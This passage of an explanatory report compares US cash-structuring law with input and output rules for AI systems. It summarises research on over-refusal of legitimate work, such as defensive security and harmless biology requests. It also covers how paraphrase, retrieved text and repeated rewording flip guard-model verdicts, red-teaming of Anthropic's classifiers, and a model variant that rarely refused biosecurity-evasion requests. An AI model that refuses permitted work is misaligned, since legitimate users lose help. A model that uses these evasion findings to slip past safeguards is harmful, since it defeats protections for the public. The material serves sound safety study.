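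Congress reversed the result within the year. A law of 23 September 1994 gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which begins "Whoever violates this section" and leaves out "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade a report, which in practice means proving that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement, but they no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

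If Rosa has never heard of the $10,000 report, she cannot have meant to evade it, so she is innocent under both versions of the law. If she knows about the report and splits her cash to avoid it, believing that this is legal, *Ratzlaf* would have protected her, but the amended statute does not. It is also no defence that the money came from a legal source. Section 5324 makes an ordinary deposit a crime because of the depositor's motive, whereas in *Gregory* the Supreme Court set the taxpayer's motive aside and looked at what she had done.

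This catches some people whose only aim is privacy. Many of the bank representatives GAO interviewed had seen customers cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones because they were uneasy about giving personal details. The bank must then file a suspicious activity report. This report contains the customer's details and an account of the suspicious behaviour, so it is more damaging than the routine form the customer tried to avoid.

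### Seizures from people with lawful income

Many small businesses risked losing their money without facing a criminal charge. Under *civil forfeiture*, the government brings a case against property instead of its owner. It needs no conviction and has to show only that the property was more likely than not involved in an offence. A series of deposits just below $10,000 could be enough for the IRS to seize everything in an account, and the owner then had to go to court to get it back.

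Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, lost about $33,000 this way in 2013. As *The New York Times* reported the following year, she said she had kept her deposits small to spare the bank paperwork. The government eventually dropped the case and returned the money. That paperwork may well have been the currency transaction report, so an innocent habit can be very close to the offence.

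The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, found in 2017 that her case was typical. It sampled 278 structuring investigations and concluded that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. It also reported that prosecutors had encouraged "quick hits", cases in which the government could seize money and settle quickly, over slower investigations of drug trafficking or money laundering. The owners could still have been guilty of structuring, which is illegal even with legally earned money, but a measure against hidden criminal cash mostly took money from legal sources.

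The IRS announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing lawful income for structuring alone. Congress put a similar limit into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. Owners can also demand an early court hearing. The Act leaves the offence itself unchanged, so someone who splits lawful income to avoid a report can still face prosecution.

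### Twenty million reports a year

Financial institutions filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2023, according to GAO, up from 12.9 million in 2002. FinCEN also received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports that year (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN releases FY 2023 Bank Secrecy Act data*, 2024).

Institutions filed 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's search portal by the end of that period. This figure could overstate or understate how many reports agents read. An agent who downloads 5,000 reports at once appears to have opened all of them, while one who reads a summary on the results screen leaves no record.

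A cash report that no one has opened can still be useful, because investigators search the whole collection for names. GAO surveyed agencies with direct access and estimated that 91% considered the cash reports important to their work. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. The cash reports seem to help mostly with cases that are already open. From 2020 to 2022, IRS criminal investigators began only about 35 cases a year from them. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, nearly 67% of IRS criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report on file, while 11.7% began from a bank filing of any kind.

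Law enforcement officials told GAO that the $10,000 line helps them because criminals know about it, and what they do to avoid it makes them easier to notice. Institutions recorded structuring in suspicious activity reports more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023, and agencies opened such reports in the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. Agencies may have opened the same report several times, so the two numbers do not give the share of reports that agencies used, but they suggest that agencies are far more interested in these reports than in the cash reports. However, the structuring reports cover customers who wanted privacy, like those the banks described, as well as criminals.

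Filing is also cheap enough to become routine. GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimates that a cash report costs the filer about $3.40, or roughly $71 million a year across all filers. Several banks and credit unions put the cost between $10 and $81 per report. Banks may exempt some business customers, but representatives of large and regional banks said they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing.

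GAO estimated that raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut these reports by 65% in 2023. If the Treasury had raised the threshold with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 that year, and filings would have fallen by at least 90%. An estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought an increase would hurt their ability to fight crime. Homeland Security investigators said a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it, which bears on the mental element of the offence.

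### The October 2025 guidance and the threshold in 2026

Software that searches for split deposits flags deposits of $9,500, although plenty of shops take in about that much. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that one or more transactions at or near $10,000 are not, by themselves, enough to require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs a further reason to suspect evasion. It would have one if a customer asked how much she could deposit without a report and then took back part of her cash.

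The agencies also said that a bank need not document a decision not to file, or separately review a customer after filing to see whether the activity has continued. They called this a clarification that changes no legal requirement, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that it relaxes stricter interpretations in earlier guidance. A Treasury official, John Hurley, had called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

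The guidance has banks focus on a customer's apparent purpose instead of transaction figures, which should spare some innocent people from being reported. But it sets only a minimum. Banks are free to keep their automated monitoring, and they risk much less by filing a needless report than by missing a money launderer, so filings may fall by less than the wording suggests.

Members of both parties have pushed to raise the threshold. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000, raise one of the floors for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000, and require inflation adjustments every five years, as ABA Banking Journal reported in *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), a House bill from January 2026, would also raise the threshold to $30,000. Under either bill, Rosa could deposit her $12,000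 at once without a report and would have no reason to split it.

In July 2026 FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers that the Treasury might raise the thresholds but had not included an increase in its current proposal on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). The figure was still $10,000 in September. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was considering increases that would take into account how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

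Section 5326 lets the Treasury impose extra reporting requirements in a chosen area, and it has used this power to lower the reporting threshold near the Mexican border. From 7 March to 2 September 2026, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, money transfer and similar businesses in listed border areas had to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000 and verify the customer's identity. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes the requirement as applying to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. Splitting cash transactions to avoid these local reports is also structuring.

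### Identity checks and information from other banks

A bank can add up Rosa's deposits only if it recognises her each time. Its staff must therefore record on a currency transaction report the specific details they used to verify her identity, such as her driving licence number. A note that she is a "known customer" is not enough.

Less than a month after Ratzlaf's tour of the banks, Congress extended identity checks to the method he had used. A law of November 1988 requires a bank to verify and record the identity of anyone who buys cashier's cheques or similar instruments with $3,000 or more in cash, whether in one purchase or several made at about the same time. Ratzlaf could have turned $100,000 into 11 cheques of less than $10,000 each. Staying below $3,000 would have taken at least 34 cheques, with more visits and more cashiers who might remember him. Identity checks at a lower amount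 make splitting slower and more conspicuous, though still possible.

They do nothing to show one bank what a customer deposited at another. Three arrangements partly fill that gap:

- All reports go into FinCEN's database, where an investigator can search for one name across every institution that filed. Agencies searched it for about 133,000 cases in 2018, according to GAO.
- Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, law enforcement can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts or transactions for a person they suspect of money laundering or terrorism.
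- Section 314(b) of the same Act protects banks from lawsuits when they share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Banks choose whether to take part, and they must notify FinCEN first.

None of the three would reveal Rosa's deposits at three banks. Each bank received $4,000 and had no duty to report it, so the database contains nothing about her. An investigator can send a 314(a) request only after finding a reason to suspect her, and a bank with one unremarkable deposit has no reason to consult its competitors under 314(b). Section 5324 clearly covers what she did if she meant to avoid a report, but somebody would have to learn of it another way, such as through a tip-off or an unrelated investigation.

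Splitting the cash among people is hard to detect even within one bank. If Rosa's two friends use their own names and accounts, the identity checks will correctly show three different customers. The bank has to discover that the three are working together, much as the payroll chatbot's provider would have to discover that a friend had asked for the second total on the employee's behalf.

People can also divide cash among companies, since each company is a separate customer. Banks therefore have to identify the people who own or control a company, its *beneficial owners*. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to specify what banks must learn about each owner and to confirm that they may ask for more when the risk justifies it. The proposal would also make permanent an exception that means banks need not identify the owners again every time the company opens an account, according to Newsroom America's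 *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that FinCEN had acknowledged in its earlier proposal on anti-money-laundering programmes that a financial institution cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

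## Rules on prompts and the evidence on paraphrase

A cashier can check whether a deposit exceeds $10,000 without knowing anything about the customer. An input rule for an AI system has to be just as quick to apply, but a prompt contains no such number to check. Providers therefore either train the model to refuse certain prompts or put a separate classifier in front of it. Both learn from examples which prompts to reject.

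### From a text to a verdict

A language model writes its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. It converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and uses it to calculate how likely each possible next word is. In *refusal training*, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model until it is most likely to begin its answer to such requests with a refusal. An answer that begins with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal.

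A model learns from its training examples what separates the refused requests from the others, which may be their purpose or only their vocabulary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by fine-tuning small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. After training on the usual refusals, which give a stock apology and then reasons, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon. It answered only 39% of a test set of harmless requests that sound alarming. When the researchers deleted the apologies from the training examples and kept the reasons, that figure rose to 71%, while the model still answered only 2% to 6% of harmful requests. They conclude that a stock apology, repeated after many different requests, teaches the model to react to superficial features that those requests share.

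*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) traced the effect inside eight open models by comparing each model's internal state just before it began to answer, with and without an irrelevant harmful word in the prompt. Different words shifted the state in much the same direction. Reversing that shift removed between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals the words had caused, and adding the shift when the prompt was unaltered produced new refusals.

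A *prompt classifier* is separate from the main model and scores each prompt before that model starts. The score might run from 0 (certainly unsafe) to 1 (certainly safe), with the provider blocking everything below a cut-off such as 0.5. In the payroll example, "What is Dana's salary?" might score 0.1. "What does the company pay Dana each year?" might score 0.6 if most of the training examples used the word "salary", so the same question would get through. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would block it, along with every harmless question that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

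### Rewording what a guard model reads

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often rewording a chatbot's answer changes the verdict of a safety classifier, which developers often call a *guard model*. The study is only indirect evidence about prompts, but Llama Guard, one of the three model families they tested, also screens prompts.

They collected answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and had a small language model paraphrase each answer and discard any version that changed the meaning. Six guard models then scored every version. An answer counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase fell on the other side of the 0.5 cut-off.

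Whether an answer flipped depended heavily on its original score. Between 36% and 75% of answers that a guard first scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of those it scored as confidently safe (0.75 or more). For scores in between, the share ranged from 24% to 83%.

| Guard model | Flipped, confidently unsafe | Flipped, confidently safe | Flipped, all scored below 0.5: before and after training | Accuracy: before and after training |
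|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 0.80% | 79%, 37% | 68.7%, 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 0.25% | 59%, 50% | 72.5%, 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 0.77% | 67%, 47% | 79.9%, 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 0.06% | 80%, 65% | 80.8%, 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 0.49% | 64%, 34% | 48.0%, 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 0.58% | 59%, 36% | 47.7%, 49.1% |

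Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many answers fall in each group, but their percentages suggest that the unsafe groups were small. The lowest rate, 35.71%, matches 5 flips in 14 answers, and 53.12% matches 17 in 32. A rate of 0.06% in a safe group requires at least 1,500 answers. The high figures are therefore probably based on a few dozen answers per guard and much less reliable than the low ones.

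Some flips may also have been correct, because the paraphrase changed the meaning. One guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, which do not mean quite the same thing. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the model that filtered the paraphrases was right only 64% of the time when it called two sentences equivalent, although it did better when the researchers accepted only its most confident judgements.

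Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all versions of an answer alike. For each set of *n* paraphrases they chose a target score and penalised the average distance from it:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the score of one paraphrase and *p̂* is the target. Using the mean as the target made the guards more consistent, partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and lowered their accuracy by about 1%. A more cautious target gave better results. If four paraphrases score between 0.10 and 0.20 and a fifth scores 0.90, the mean is about 0.3, but the researchers' method moves the target down towards the main group, for example to the 25th percentile.

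After this training, the average flip rate among confidently unsafe answers fell from 52% to 8%. That drop exaggerates the gain, because the training also moved many answers into a different group. Rescaling the scores alone, which cannot change any verdict, lowered the rate to 32%. Judged by the cut-off that determines whether an answer is blocked, 34% to 65% of the answers scored unsafe still flipped. Flips among answers scored safe became slightly more common in five of the six guards, though they stayed below 4%.

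After the training, accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five guards and fell by 0.1 points in the sixth. But a consistent guard can still be inaccurate. Both ShieldGemma models were wrong about half the time even after the training.

### Harmless text around the same request

A verdict can also change when the request stays the same. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested 6,795 harmful requests with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each. Five guard models changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24%. About 72% of those changes were from flagging the harmful request to passing it.

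The same guards changed 8.4% of their verdicts on answers. The researchers checked a sample of 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse. A single passage caused most of the effect. Giving the guards more time to reason, or telling them that the text might contain retrieved documents, helped only a little.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model complies. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, sent 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models complied fully in 75.3% of cases when they received the request alone. That fell to 57.8% when an invented chat history showed the assistant refusing the same request, and rose to 81.0% when the invented history showed it agreeing. Even after an invented refusal, the models answered clearly benign requests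 in 397 of 400 cases. As with the guard models' middle scores, context had the most influence where the right verdict was already in doubt.

### Ordinary and chosen rewordings

The most reassuring measurements come from guards that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took 1,220 proposed actions and changed only the wording of the user requests that led to them. They measured how many more verdicts changed than when they altered only a few spaces. Across six kinds of English rewording, general-purpose guards changed at most an extra 1.4% of their verdicts, and guards built for agents changed up to 3.5%. Translation had a larger effect, and one specialised guard changed an extra 10.5% of its verdicts when the requests were in Swahili.

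The best guard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed none of its verdicts. It also gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request. It was stable because it judged the proposed action and everything the agent had done so far, which makes it closer to an output rule than an input rule.

Models that decide from the prompt are easier to sway. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that their eight models tended to refuse and replaced the most influential word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Similar substitutions also made the models answer more harmful requests. Adding one irrelevant harmful word to requests that the models had been answering raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. One model could usually identify the stray word when asked in a separate chat, yet the word still made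 it refuse more often. These were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

The two studies are compatible because Demirkiran and Ernstberger used everyday rewordings, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched for the word that mattered most. An average over everyday rewordings is a good guide to how a filter treats ordinary users, but someone trying to defeat the filter can keep rewording a prompt until one version works. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that keeps track of earlier refusals can stop the series early, but doing so requires an aggregation rule.

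### When honest and harmful users send the same words

Even a classifier unaffected by wording could not tell honest users from attackers who send the same dual-use prompt. If 990 honest people and 10 attackers send it, an input rule can answer all 1,000, refuse all 1,000, or refuse some at random. Refusing a random half would stop about 5 attackers and 495 honest people, and refusing any other fraction would also stop about the same share of each group.

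This affects honest users who do security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused or gave only evasive help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 30.5% for prompts that contained attackers' vocabulary and 11.2% for the rest. It was 43.8% for prompts about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack.

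The models refused more often when students stated that they were authorised, rejecting 21.8% of those prompts compared with 11.6% of the others. Part of that gap could reflect harder tasks, but when the researchers removed the statement from the same prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

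The suspicion is reasonable, since anyone can type that they are authorised. Accepting such claims would let in anyone willing to lie, while ignoring them would leave the original ambiguity. Prosecutors in a structuring case can prove purpose with evidence from outside the deposit, such as a string of visits to other banks, but a prompt classifier can use only the text.

Providers resolve the conflict in very different ways. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests, which involved harmless, borderline or dangerous biological targets. Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 78.3% of the requests about harmless targets. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.9% of them, but in a separate test of plainly harmful requests it refused just once in 75 attempts. Grok 4.20 distinguished most sharply between harmless and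 dangerous targets. That distinction is an imperfect measure of success, because legitimate researchers also work on dangerous targets and the wording of a request does not prove who sent it.

### The developer's own instructions

Developers write inputs too. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model receives with each user's message and is supposed to prioritize. The payroll company's might be "Never reveal an individual's salary." Because anyone can read such a sentence, regulators have begun to treat system prompts as evidence of how a system behaves.

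*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes two policies that cover system prompts. Under a US executive order of July 2025, companies selling language models to the federal government may disclose a model's system prompt to help show that the model is ideologically neutral. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI asks developers to include the system prompt in the specification they give to evaluators. The European approach is easier to defend because the evaluators also test the model.

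In August 2026 the same three researchers argued against relying on such documents in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*. They accept that a system prompt can reveal what a developer intends, and that a record of changes helps investigators after an incident. But a regulator who approves the wording approves only the developer's stated intention, and the model may not follow it. A company could also publish instructions that satisfy a regulator while fine-tuning the model to behave differently. Approving a system prompt is therefore like judging a transaction in tax law by its form rather than its substance, which here is the model's behaviour.

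Their earlier review of 287 papers found contradictory claims about whether system prompts make models safer, more accurate or more consistent. The review catalogues researchers' claims and does not measure current models. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) adds that the effect may vary because values instilled during training can limit how far a system prompt overrides them.

Weidener and colleagues measured how system prompts affect refusals by running 36 of their biology requests under four alternative prompts, one of which told the model to refuse when in doubt. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points in two Anthropic models, where a filter outside the model produced most of the refusals. In models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, they varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mainly because of the instruction to refuse when in doubt. A regulator therefore cannot tell from reading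 a system prompt how much it will affect refusals.

### Where input rules work well

Despite these weaknesses, an input rule can act before the model answers. The provider does not pay to generate a long text and then discard it, and no harmful passage can appear on the screen while a filter is still checking the rest. When an agent can send emails or delete files, refusing early also means there are no actions to undo. A separate classifier is also easy to maintain because the provider can update it without retraining the main model, as She and colleagues point out.

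Input rules also stop people who make little effort to hide what they want. In Kim and Kim's experiment, with 256 safety examples in the usual form, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 2% of plainly worded harmful requests. It complied 21% of the time on four benchmarks that imitate deliberate attempts to get past safeguards. The requests differed between the tests, so disguise may not explain the whole gap, but the rule clearly worked better against direct questions. If a prompt openly states a harmful purpose but the answer would look harmless, only a check on the prompt can use that information.

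A provider can send the prompts its classifier flags to a slower, more expensive check that also reads the answer, rather than refusing them all outright. If the classifier flags 2% of traffic, the expensive check runs only on that 2%, and an honest user whose prompt is wrongly flagged gets a short delay instead of a refusal. The provider can then set a stricter cut-off, which makes it harder for a reworded prompt to score as safe.

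## Rules on single outputs

A provider can judge a model's answers during training, by rewarding those that stay within its policy, and during use, by running a classifier that checks each answer and cuts off forbidden ones. OpenAI published its training method, *safe completion*, in August 2025, and Anthropic has published detailed tests of classifiers.

### How safe-completion training works

In the first, supervised stage, Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model safety-related prompts along with OpenAI's written policy on each subject, and told it to consult the policy before answering. Another model discarded the unsafe answers. The researchers then trained the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers but left the policy out of the prompt, so the model had to learn to apply it from memory.

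OpenAI had already used this procedure to teach models when to comply and when to refuse. In the new examples, the model answers harmless requests in full and gives general guidance on restricted subjects without operational detail. When it cannot safely help at all, it declines with a brief reason and offers some alternatives.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score times its safety score (*r* = *h* × *s*). Suppose a detailed answer to a borderline question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The detailed answer gets a reward of 0.18 and the overview gets 0.6, so training favours the overview. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. A refusal with useful alternatives gets more, because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help.

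OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The model may therefore describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, but it may not explain how to carry them out. In Kaplow's terms, the new test is a standard, because someone has to decide what "materially" means in each case. During training, the model that assigns the safety score makes that decision.

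### Results by type of intent

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, two commercial models that also differ in many ways besides safety training.

Every model generated four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts taken from ChatGPT traffic. An automated grader classified the intent behind each prompt from its wording, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

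| Apparent intent | Controlled experiment: safety | Controlled experiment: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety | GPT-5 against o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Higher |

The controlled experiment is the better evidence about the method. It shows a safety gain mainly on dual-use prompts, where refusal training had been weakest, and a slight drop in safety on malicious prompts about illicit activity. GPT-5's 10-point gain on malicious prompts may therefore come more from its other improvements than from safe completion.

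The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from how helpfulness is scored. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one that offers suitable alternatives can score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or more by refusing more usefully.

The new training also made failures less serious. In a separate test on 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

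OpenAI ran all these tests itself, but it also recruited outside reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing its policy. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The results for GPT-5 and o3 were similar, with reviewers rating 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's safe.

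### Safe completion in later models

OpenAI has kept this approach. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) By September 2026, the main measure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was the "safe completion rate", or how often the model's responses and actions comply with policy. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately.

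According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. In biology, however, Astra scored slightly lower than Sol for not over-refusing benign prompts (0.978, down from 0.989), though it scored higher for safety on dual-use prompts (0.970, up from 0.911). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar trade-off when it tested the safeguarded system. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

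OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter limit to accounts it considers high-risk. For these accounts, the model refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally answer. Whether an answer is acceptable now depends partly on who is asking, which the answer doesn't show.

Trained behaviour can also change from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening when its separate biology classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. Variants with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout, so the other safeguards compensated for the weakness in training.

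### Stopping an answer as it appears

Most chatbots display an answer as they write it, so a filter that checked only finished answers would have to delay the whole answer or let the user read it unchecked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that Anthropic built to check an answer while the model is still writing it.

The classifier's rules come from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model writes examples of each category, and the developers add paraphrases and translations before training the classifier on them. To change the policy, they edit the list and generate new examples.

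After each *token* (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If *z*<sub>τ</sub> is its raw score after token τ, and σ is a function that converts raw scores into probabilities, the estimate after token *t* is:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The estimate is the highest probability so far, so it never falls. If the probabilities for four tokens are 0.05, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.40, and the cut-off is 0.8, the system stops at the third token, and the lower value at the fourth cannot restart the answer. Training on the maximum alone was unstable, so Sharma and colleagues first trained on each token's probability separately and gradually shifted to the maximum.

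Both main versions tested also had an input classifier. Human *red-teamers*, people paid to look for ways past a safeguard, attacked the prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service.

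The later version used a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this version with its low refusal rate.

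### Judging the prompt and the answer together

In January 2026, Anthropic described an *exchange classifier* to replace the separate input and output classifiers (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). It scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. Separate classifiers had missed some harmful exchanges because a prompt and an answer can each look harmless when the harm is visible only in the combination.

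The researchers compared four systems using eight forbidden questions about the same kinds of weapons. They counted it as a serious failure when a single method of attack got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused |
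|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier failed about half as often per query as the separate classifiers, but it failed only twice in 226,000 queries, which is too few failures to establish a difference. At the separate classifiers' rate, the same number of queries would have produced about four. If the two systems were equally robust and the failures independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. One more failure would have reduced its advantage from a factor of about 2.1 to 1.4.

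Other evidence also favours the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. These numbers are small too, and the two systems protected different Claude models, although the researchers argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them.

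The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the separate classifiers, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier screened all traffic and passed on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the chatbot's internal state. The chatbot has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example using Google's Gemma models, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The full system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone.

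Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious failure. The exchange classifier, at its measured failure rate, would have had between one and two over the same number of queries, so the test cannot show which is more robust. No attack on the final system drew out answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack on the two-stage system did so during the paid testing programme either, but experts outside the programme later succeeded, using automated tools and considerable effort.

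The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure comes from the later version in the 2025 paper, which covered only chemical weapons. The 0.38% was also an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, whereas the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. The separate classifiers in the 2026 comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. To the extent that the figures are comparable, most of the improvement came before the exchange classifier. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier alone but uses much less compute.

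### Grok and the dispute over capability

A filter at the provider acts before an image or text can spread, while much of the law on online platforms applies after somebody has published it. The difference became important in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some of the images showed minors.

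French prosecutors opened an investigation, and the British regulator Ofcom acted under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce risks in the design of their services. X responded by blocking certain prompts in some countries. This input rule applied only in those countries, so it did little for a person in Britain when someone generated an image of them elsewhere and shared it in Britain.

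*Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, a commentary on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that regulators should restrict the capability to make deepfakes as well as the deepfakes themselves. Content rules, such as orders to remove posts or suspend users, deal with one image at a time while the system can keep producing more. They also treat a platform as merely a host for what users create, whereas Grok made the images itself. The commentary compares the capability to a product defect, for which the manufacturer is responsible even if a customer triggers it.

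The commentary's argument against relying on removal is strong, but its term "capability" covers measures as different as exclusions from training data and safety features. A filter that inspects every finished image before the user sees it is both a safety feature and an output rule. Such a filter would answer most of the objections to removal, since it works wherever the user is and prevents publication. X could impose it without weakening Grok's ability to produce other images.

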